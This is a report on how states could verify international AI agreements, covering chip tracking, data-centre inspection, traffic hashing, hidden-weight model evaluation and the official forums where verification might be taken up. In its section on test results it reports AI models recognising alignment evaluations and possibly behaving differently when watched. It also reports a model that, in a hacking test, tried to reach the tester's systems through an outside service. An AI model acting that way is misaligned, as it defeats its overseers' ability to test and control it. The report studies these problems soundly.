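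They rate location checks more highly. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method cannot follow chips in transit or in a warehouse, and it depends on the key remaining secret. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that current chips may not protect their keys from a well-equipped state.

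Inspectors can visit a data centre, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the register and leave cameras behind. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as established and highly effective, but expensive and intrusive. They also describe a 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left. Inspectors therefore need to check that a sample of the machines works, as well as read the labels.

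### Looking for undeclared sites

A state can start looking for undeclared data centres in satellite images. Ten thousand H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit) draw about 10 megawatts, and a site that draws that much power usually needs cooling towers or large water chillers. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

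The signs fade quickly below that size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. They cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is only one open study, and its sample had few small sites. Intelligence agencies may do better.

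Electricity records have a similar limit, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw nearly constant power day and night, as data centres do. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for investigators to examine individually. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts was 10,000 to 30,000, among millions of businesses with similar demand.

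Outsiders can estimate both the location and the capacity of a large site that is already known. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee (*Our latest work*). Analysts would have less information about a site that a government was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they consider the upper end of that range difficult to conceal.

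### A month of computing

A simple calculation shows how accurate these methods would have to be. Suppose that an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more. A chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice it achieves 40 percent of that speed. With 10,000 chips, the run takes

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. That is 6.9 million chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour.

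A site with these 10,000 chips would be just large enough for satellites to find fairly reliably. With 1,000 chips, the run would take about 290 days, but satellites would probably miss the site. Developers can also divide a run among several sites, though this is somewhat less efficient. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

But 10,000 chips are only 0.05 percent of the world's 20.2 million. A register could rule out the banned run by itself only if it accounted for all but one chip in 2,000, and a million chips, a hundred times that margin, may be untraceable. The accounts at large reprocessing plants had the same weakness, but inspectors can count chips individually, unlike plutonium in solution. Many of the untraceable chips are also probably scattered among small owners who could not easily combine them.

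The choice of cap also matters. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The same 10,000 chips would reach the lowest cap in three days and the highest in about eight years.

### Checking declared work

At a known data centre, inspectors have to show that the chips had no time for a banned run. They add up the available chip-hours, subtract those they have verified and see whether the remainder would be enough for such a run. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors could not verify one percent of those, the remainder would be 8.8 million, more than the 6.9 million needed for the run in the example.

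This accounting requires a trustworthy record of what the chips did. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent. Secure meters would have to go into new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough data centres had them.

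Recording network traffic could be quicker because it works with existing chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), sets out a design for two rival states:

1. A device on the cables in and out of a group of servers copies the traffic and calculates hashes, short codes that change if any part of the data changes.
2. Only the hashes leave the site. The operator keeps the data, with a statement of the work it belongs to.
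3. The other state later picks hashes at random and asks the operator to produce the data behind them.
4. The operator feeds the data into an isolated computing room on the site. Computers supplied by each side check it against the hashes and repeat the declared work.
5. If the two sides' computers agree, the system releases a brief result, such as confirmation that the work was as declared.

Because the hashes leave first, the operator cannot rewrite the record after learning which parts the other side will check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar gateway and leaves undeclared chips to other methods.

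Random checks reduce the work of inspection, as they do in a plutonium store. If 1 percent of the logged segments of work are false, 299 independent checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly changes with the length of the log. At a site with a million chips, the banned run would need only 0.1 percent of the year's chip-hours, so inspectors would need 2,995 checks for the same 95 percent chance.

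The calculation assumes that repeating a computation gives exactly the same answer if the record is accurate. Computers round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total, and different chips may use different orders. *Verde* (2025) describes a way to fix the order so that results match to the last bit. It also describes how a referee can settle a dispute between two parties who get different results. The referee finds the first step at which the results diverge, then the single operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

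Even rare technical faults could cause false alarms. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed to reproduce, a set of 299 checks would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, and the same rate would produce 1,000 false alarms per million. The agreement will not last long if governments treat every mismatch as cheating, but accepting every excuse will remove its deterrent effect. Cankaya wants governments to test the system for typical faults and agree in advance on how to investigate other mismatches.

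Sensors outside the chip offer a separate check. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes a test that used a current sensor attached to one Nvidia H200 and software trained on recordings of permitted work. The software detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It needed no examples of cheating, but it did need an honest and complete recording of the permitted work.

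This is a good result for a method that had little experimental support when Ansari reviewed it in April, but it came from one chip and a small model. At the same false alarm rate, 10,000 chips monitored separately would set off more than 1,100 alarms an hour. Since a large training run uses thousands of chips, inspectors could reduce that number by responding only when many chips behave oddly at the same time, but this approach would have to be tested on a real cluster.

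### Readiness and cost

Most recent studies judge that physical inspection is ready, provided governments let inspectors in, but that checking computations without exposing secrets needs more development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that the rules would apply to military and intelligence work. The table compares the main estimates.

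| Study | Method | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Avellar and Grunewald | Inspections and location checks | Within about a year |
| Scher and Thiergart | One type of secure monitor added to existing chips | Designed and tested in under two years |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules on data-centre computing | Within five years |
| Ansari | Secure meters inside new chips | About five to eight years, including deployment |
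| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Hardware methods for use between states | From two years to never |

Some of the disagreement is about what verification has to achieve. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitored sites are the easier part of the problem, because inspectors who are unsure what the chips are doing can have the power switched off. Ansari is more doubtful, because secure meters and proofs of training are the least developed methods and, in Ansari's view, the ones a treaty most needs. A treaty that stops AI work altogether needs much less technology than one that lets most of it continue in private. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

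The studies also differ on whose computers should repeat the declared work. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified and trust. Cankaya thinks rival states should give up on trusting the same processor, because nuclear specialists spent three decades trying to build shared electronics and succeeded only with very simple devices. In this design, each side trusts only its own computers, and both need to inspect only simple parts such as the glass splitters that copy signals in optical fibres. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* allows either the operator or the verifier to repeat the work inside an enclosure that the other controls. The operator can also supply a mathematical proof that the work was done as declared, without revealing anything else.

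Cost estimates cover only parts of a system. Cankaya's target for a complete system is less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so 1 percent of the whole site would be $380 million. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), Cankaya estimates that the initial cost of recording traffic at the boundary would be under 0.01 percent of the cost of the data centre, or less than $3.8 million for a site of that size. Traffic between chips inside the building is much heavier and harder to record.

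Many of these authors want an agreement, which may incline them towards optimism. Scher, Thiergart and Cankaya wrote their papers for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building very powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. But Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, also call for more testing before the US and China settle on particular methods (*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

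### Evaluating a model whose weights stay hidden

For the third sample rule, inspectors have to test a model that its developer will not hand over, often with questions they do not want the developer to see. A "trusted execution environment", a locked area inside a chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into, can protect both the model and the questions. The developer first calculates a hash of the model's weights. Both sides then read and approve the test program. The developer loads the encrypted model, the inspectors load their encrypted questions, and the chip signs a statement identifying the program it is running. The chip releases only the agreed result, such as a score.

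Later, inspectors can compare the hash with the hash of the model in public use, to check that the developer did not submit a weaker model. But a hash changes completely when a single weight changes, and developers update their models often, so the agreement would have to specify which updates require a new evaluation.

Nvidia already sells chips with this feature. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the feature makes some kinds of verification possible now, but doubts that it would withstand every attack a state could mount. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the available versions did not yet work across several chips sharing one task, which large models generally require.

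### What a test result can prove

Even if all this works and inspectors know they have tested the right model, they have only its answers to the questions they asked. A poor score on a test of weapons knowledge may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the questions failed to draw it out, or that the model or its developer held back. Counting chips involves no comparable doubt, because a working chip is either present or absent.

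Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the activity of its internal parts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a frontier model's inner workings to another party. These techniques can provide evidence about a particular answer, but they cannot certify that a model lacks a dangerous ability or will always follow a rule.

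Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so a model that behaves better when it suspects a test could pass and then act differently in use.

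A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result. Anthropic looked for such an effect with interpretability tools and a second model acting as judge. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a blog post on the company's safety report, says that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating the size or direction of the change in the model's behaviour, both of which an inspector would need to correct a test result. Seismologists never had this problem, because recording an explosion does not change how it shakes the ground.

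Some models cheat openly. In one AISI test of hacking skills, a setup mistake made the task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

Better tests would help, but MIRI's *Summary* of the work by Scher and Thiergart, updated for 2026, says that models are still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. For now, verifiers could confirm that a developer ran a required evaluation on a particular model and report the score, but they could not reliably determine whether the model is safe.

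### Thresholds that age

A cap on training compute avoids these problems because verifiers count operations instead of judging the model. The cap works only as long as dangerous abilities take more operations than it allows, and developers keep finding ways to get the same results with fewer.

Prices roughly show the speed. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard AI test was falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a five- to tenfold fall each year. Both figures are for the price of using a model. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, and cheaper chips would not affect a cap counted in operations. The compute needed for training has probably fallen more slowly than these prices.

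Even if the number of operations needed to train a model with a given ability fell much more slowly, by a factor of three a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in just over two years. A thousand chips could then train it in 29 days. Banned training would have moved from a site that satellites can usually find to one that looks like other air-conditioned buildings.

Regulators also face pressure to raise compute thresholds. Ansari notes that the compute used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to single out the few most advanced models, but the threshold has to come down if the aim is to prevent a particular dangerous ability.

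A cap on the main training run also leaves out the computing developers later use to improve the finished model or let it work longer on each problem. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review adds a separate limit of 10²³ operations for later training. Counting operations is also an imperfect way to measure how much AI is used. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because memory and connections between chips matter too.

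Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a register of data centres does little to help control who uses the model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best published models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the most advanced models on several tests. An agreement aimed at a specific danger would therefore have to limit training before a model that poses that danger exists, and lower its threshold as methods improve. Each reduction would bring more sites, including smaller ones, under inspection.

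## 2023 to 2026: the bodies and talks where AI verification could be taken up

Most methods for checking AI chips and models come from researchers outside government, and few have been tested under realistic conditions. Someone would have to combine them, run them at working data centres, let hostile teams attack them and tell governments what failed. Several official bodies and talks now deal with AI internationally, and some could do part of that work.

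### Scientists who advise the United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres created a Scientific Advisory Board in 2023 to advise him. It has the same name as the OPCW's board but serves no treaty. Seven outside scientists sit on it with the chief scientists of UN agencies.

On 13 June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board published a six-page brief on verifying frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The brief draws on published research and a roundtable with 15 specialists, including Baker, Harack, Scher and Trager, who each wrote or co-wrote one of the main studies of AI verification. The brief is a fair summary of what these researchers think, but because it drew on their views, its agreement with their studies is weak evidence that the brief or the studies are right.

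Its most concrete idea is a reporting system in which a developer would notify its own government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would confirm the notice before letting the run start. At first the rule would apply only to large runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers this technically feasible but does not address the political obstacles. One practical weakness is that developers who own their data centres would be confirming their own notices. Others could avoid the check by renting chips in a country outside the system.

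The board also suggested legal protection for whistleblowers, and neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. According to its disclaimer, the brief gives the board's independent assessment and not necessarily the UN's view. No government has to respond to it.

The UN's newer body is larger and has a formal mandate from governments. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, reports that the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve until February 2029. They first met on 3 March 2026.

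The panel's main task is to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations says the panel may also update the General Assembly up to twice a year, form working groups, consult outside experts and write briefs on subjects it considers important. The panel could write a brief on verification without asking governments for a new mandate, although verification is not one of its named tasks. It could not do much testing, because it has no laboratory and no right to demand data from companies.

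The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. According to a United Nations press release (2026), the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says that governments want the panel's assessments to take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. That balance would be very hard to keep when the panel assesses verification, because a finding that some method works could weaken a government's best argument against a treaty.

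### Institutes that already test models

A few governments have their own AI testers, such as Britain's AISI. In November 2024, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union launched an international network in San Francisco to make their testing methods more consistent. The founding countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

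In joint exercises, several of the network's institutes have tested the same model and compared results. Small differences in how they set up a test could change the score, much as the seismologists' four data centres produced different lists of events in 1991.

The network has no treaty to support. Its members answer to their own governments, and companies usually give them access to unreleased models voluntarily. They study what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Checking whether another state has kept a promise would also require evidence about chips and undeclared sites. China was not a founding member, so although the network could develop methods for an agreement with China, it could not show that Chinese experts would trust them.

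### Military AI and autonomous weapons

The UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, with no treaty text to negotiate. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchanges could lead to a permanent forum to bring together a patchwork of existing initiatives. They expect this to be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. Without agreed rules, a technical group on verification would have had to guess what to check.

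Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, have gone further. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers and has no inspectorate. A group of governmental experts has discussed the subject for years. Any party to the convention can take part in the group, which reports to the parties, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). The group's chair told a UN meeting in September 2026 that the group had adopted its report on three years of work on 4 September, by consensus, according to a UN transcript.

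The parties then had to decide what the experts should do next. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October, with 15 days in 2027, 15 in 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of those sessions. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

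On 21 November the parties agreed to start drawing up rules, with 2028 as the target. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia, Israel and other big arms producers weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding.

This is the only UN forum described here that has the task of drafting rules for AI. Public accounts of the decision cover the timetable and legal status of those rules, but do not mention a group to work out how to check compliance. Checking would be hard because a drone can look the same whether an officer or its software approves each target, and an operator could change the software after an inspection. Still, it is easier to study how to check compliance before the wording is final, because the experts can still choose a definition that can be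 checked.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under President Trump, the two governments had to start again.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, first in May. The May summit apparently did not restart regular official talks on AI, since American specialists were still discussing the prospects for them in June. One of these specialists, R. David Edelman, had spent seven years in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, a podcast recorded at a UN conference, he and Ryan Hass discussed risks that worry both countries, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons.

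On September 20th the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out American export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, which also covered tariffs and investment (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the governments agreed to set up the alert channel and continue the dialogue, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

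An alert channel is useful in an emergency but verifies very little. The country where an incident happens decides whether to report it, and the other country cannot tell whether silence means that nothing went wrong. The two governments would also need to agree on which incidents to report. If they include cases where a model breaks out of a company's test environment and engineers shut it down an hour later, each side may have to reveal embarrassing failures at its leading companies. But if they include only incidents that cause damage abroad, the warning may arrive too late. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

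On 10 November Bessent described a wider purpose for what the administration calls a dialogue on "superintelligence". He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the official talks have come to technical work. If American and Chinese testers had to explain their methods to each other, they would at least find out whether they meant the same thing by a dangerous capability. But each country would still test its own models and could choose what to tell the other.

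The presidents met again in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, but by early December there was no public report of a separate November round.

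Bessent did announce one result, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) described the understanding more narrowly, as one against AI launching major strikes on its own, and noted that neither government had explained how it would work.

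The two descriptions would require very different checks. Armies make thousands of small decisions with the help of software, such as which truck to repair or which radar signal to look at, and nobody could monitor a human's part in all of them. Major strikes are few enough for commanders to record who approved each one. But an outsider would have trouble telling whether the officer examined the target or just pressed a button, and military secrecy would probably prevent outsiders from seeing the record.

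Neither government has announced a verification provision for the alert channel or the statement on human control, or a technical working group under the dialogue. Both countries would have to decide whom to send to such a group. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists seven Chinese ministries and agencies with an interest in AI safety, as well as the armed forces and new technical networks, but no evaluator with clear authority over frontier AI risks. According to the paper, building a set of arrangements, rather than a single arms control treaty, would take the two countries at least one or two years. These arrangements could include channels between expert bodies.

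### Unofficial groundwork by American and Chinese scholars

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, a non-governmental organisation, released a paper by twelve researchers from China and Western countries on how governments might verify AI commitments. The paper does not bind any government, but the researchers could discuss possible arrangements without appearing to make concessions on their governments' behalf.

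Shih and colleagues begin with past US-China cooperation and then ask how to turn a general aim into a claim that someone can check. "Keep AI under human control" is too vague for an inspector to check, but chip records and a site visit could support or contradict a claim such as "This data centre trained no model above an agreed size in March."

They group the ways of checking such claims into three approaches, which they regard as complementary:

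- **Oversight-based verification** relies on people and institutions. Audits and inspections are the obvious examples.
- **Proof-based verification** relies on technical evidence that the other side can check for itself, such as a mathematical proof that a computation took place as declared.
- **Infrastructure-based verification** relies on the equipment AI runs on, for example secure chips or sensors in a data centre.

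The paper also considers how the two countries could do research and development that both would trust. Neither is likely to trust a device the other built alone, a problem specialists in warhead inspection also faced. Joint work on secure chips could help, but American export controls, which the September proposal left out, would soon be an obstacle.

Shih and colleagues also think that public authorities and industry will need to be involved in finding workable arrangements. Scholars can experiment with rented chips, but they cannot promise inspectors access to a company's largest data centres.

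### No mandate to build and test

None of the official bodies and talks covered here has a published mandate to design and test a verification system for AI agreements. The table compares what each can do.

| Body or talks | Mandate | Link to a negotiation | Power to run tests | Access to industry data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Advise the Secretary-General on science | None | None | No right of access |
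| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Informs the UN's policy dialogue | None | No right of access, but may consult experts |
| Network of safety institutes | Make model testing more consistent | None | Yes, on models | Some, usually by agreement with companies |
| UN exchanges on military AI | Informal discussion | None | None | None |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Draw up rules by 2028 | Direct | None announced | None announced |
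| US-China dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Direct contact between governments, but no treaty talks | None announced | Whatever each government provides |

The UN panel could begin soonest, with a brief on which methods need testing and what would count as success. The United States and China could set up a joint technical group under their dialogue to run the tests, without waiting for other UN members to agree. They would have to include chipmakers and AI companies, which own most of the equipment the group would need.

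## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which are disputed

Several authors have proposed joint technical work on ways to verify an AI agreement. Daley, the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, wants government agencies, AI laboratories, chipmakers, cloud companies and independent scientists to test candidate systems together before treaty positions harden. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, go further and propose a permanent inspectorate with a global monitoring network. Most of this advice is based on a few arms control cases, which do not always support it.

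### Setting up the group

Daley's argument for preparing before negotiations begin relies on the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), which tested its seismic network years before a treaty needed it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, also recommends early preparation. The historical record supports this advice fairly well, since the negotiators of 1994 took over a tested design, while those of 1958 had data from one underground explosion. But some governments have objected that nobody can design checks on nuclear disarmament before the rules exist, and this is partly true of AI. Engineers can already study how to record a data centre's network traffic, but they cannot settle which jobs count as "training" until they know what a treaty would ban.

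The GSE avoided many disputes because its mandate covered only seismology and left governments to judge what verification was adequate. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from Amodo, a hardware firm building a pilot system, makes a related request, asking governments and companies which claims they most want to check, since some tools work for only one claim. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists claims about training runs, safety tests, a model's abilities and its later use, which are too many for one small group to cover.

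A mandate may restrict the group to the wrong subject. The GSE could prepare only the seismic part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system. An AI group limited to training runs might work for years and then find that the dangerous improvements come from running finished models for longer on each problem. A safer mandate would limit the number of claims and let the experts choose the methods.

Dahlman thinks the GSE's formal link to the Conference on Disarmament helped it get resources from governments. IFP's proposal would give an AI group a similar link through the US-China dialogue. The link is not enough if governments send the wrong people. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* points out that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation to the 2024 talks in Geneva, which achieved little. A dialogue between two rivals can also end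 abruptly over a trade dispute, so an AI group would need a mandate that stays in force when negotiations stop, as the GSE's did for years.

### Trials, thresholds and industry

The value of joint trials is probably the best-supported of these lessons. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025), who write about technical cooperation on AI between rivals, credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements, and Amodo also cites it. The GSE learned only from its 1991 test how often its data centres would disagree. VEREX never tested its combinations of measures for the biological weapons treaty.

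The case for thresholds that can change comes mainly from nuclear safeguards. According to Baker, the negotiators of 1970 and 1971 assumed that national intelligence agencies would find secret plants and that most states could not master every step of making nuclear fuel. Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, proved them wrong. The main remedy was the Additional Protocol, a 1997 legal instrument that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access so that they can look for undeclared nuclear activities. But each state had to accept it separately, and some have not. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection procedures to need continuous revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

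Parties that can revise a number may still leave it unchanged. The IAEA kept its 8 kg figure for plutonium despite the criticism, and members of the chemical weapons treaty did not change its lists until after the Salisbury poisoning. Baker adds that the safeguards negotiators feared states might use flexibility to weaken the system. An AI agreement could lower its threshold every year unless the parties voted to keep it, so that inaction would not leave an outdated figure in place.

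Andersson Sundén and colleagues want an AI inspectorate to copy the OPCW's way of involving industry. Chemical companies helped negotiators by hosting trial inspections, but the industry also got much of what it wanted in the final text of the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI companies could have even more influence, because outsiders know little about their systems. The companies should help design a trial, since it needs their equipment, but should not decide what counts as passing.

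### The transparency-security trade-off

Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn how it could be defeated in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why agreements are rare. A state could remove that fear by giving its rival enough access, but states often refuse because the access is dangerous to them.

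Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. An agreement has to meet two conditions. Cheating must be likely enough to come to light that it does not pay, and the monitoring must not give the other side such a military advantage that it would rather break the deal and exploit it. Suppose that secret arming succeeds in any one period with probability λ, after which everyone knows about it, and that monitoring detects an attempt still under way with probability τ. The chance that cheating comes to light in that period is

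λ + τ(1 − λ).

In the model, the chance of exposure multiplied by what the cheat would lose if the deal collapsed must be at least as large as the expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming. If λ is 5 percent and satellites alone detect 10 percent of attempts, the chance of exposure is 14.5 percent. Inspectors who detect 80 percent would raise it to 81 percent. But if those inspectors also learn where the air defences are weak, the agreement may meet this first condition and fail the second.

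Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three cases that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in two centuries: Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service because the office that had hidden weapons programmes also protected him from American-backed plots. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had the programmes. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement could make the same mistake if a government kept them out of a military data centre for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

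The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that better design can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own sensitive plants on those terms. The two sides settled on continuous access to one production site in each country. At the Soviet site, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' objections came more from bureaucracy and embarrassment than from any real danger.

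A data centre is a harder case because it may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs on the same machines. Daley warns that monitors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do national-security work. Harack and colleagues add that armed forces may not want rivals to know where their chips are, and describe hardware that could report on its own use without revealing its exact location. But inspectors could not then easily visit the chips to check the report.

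Model weights are also more exposed than a missile design in one respect, since anyone who copies the file has a working model. But the file is large. If it is one terabyte and the monitoring equipment is allowed to send out only one megabyte a day, leaking all of it through that channel would take more than 2,700 years. A message that half the chips are broken would fit into a few bytes. Limits on data volume therefore protect weights much better than they protect military secrets.

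Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from a Chinese university research centre, believes cryptography can already prove facts to outsiders without exposing a model's weights or data. Daley is more cautious because better software lets monitors infer more from the same records. The inspected state then shares less, which creates more doubt and leads to demands for more access. To slow this cycle, Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check exactly what the monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has yet shown that a whole system could withstand a hostile government.

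### When verification is a pretext

Even a verification system that leaked no sensitive information might make little difference if governments decide on political grounds and cite verification afterwards as the reason. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I, between the superpowers, scored 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the researchers thought politics explained the exceptions better than danger did. They chose the weights behind the scores and did not measure political conditions separately, so their explanation is plausible, but the study did not really test it.

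The objection is especially serious for AI. Harack and colleagues mention a pessimistic reading of history in which states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute. Daley concedes that a country that expects a permanent advantage from winning the AI race would have little reason to let a rival monitor it.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents can block agreements because monitoring strict enough to satisfy them is usually too dangerous to accept. If so, safer monitoring would weaken the opponents' case. This argument fits the missile treaty better than it fits the test-ban talks of 1963, when the American military's objections went well beyond detection.

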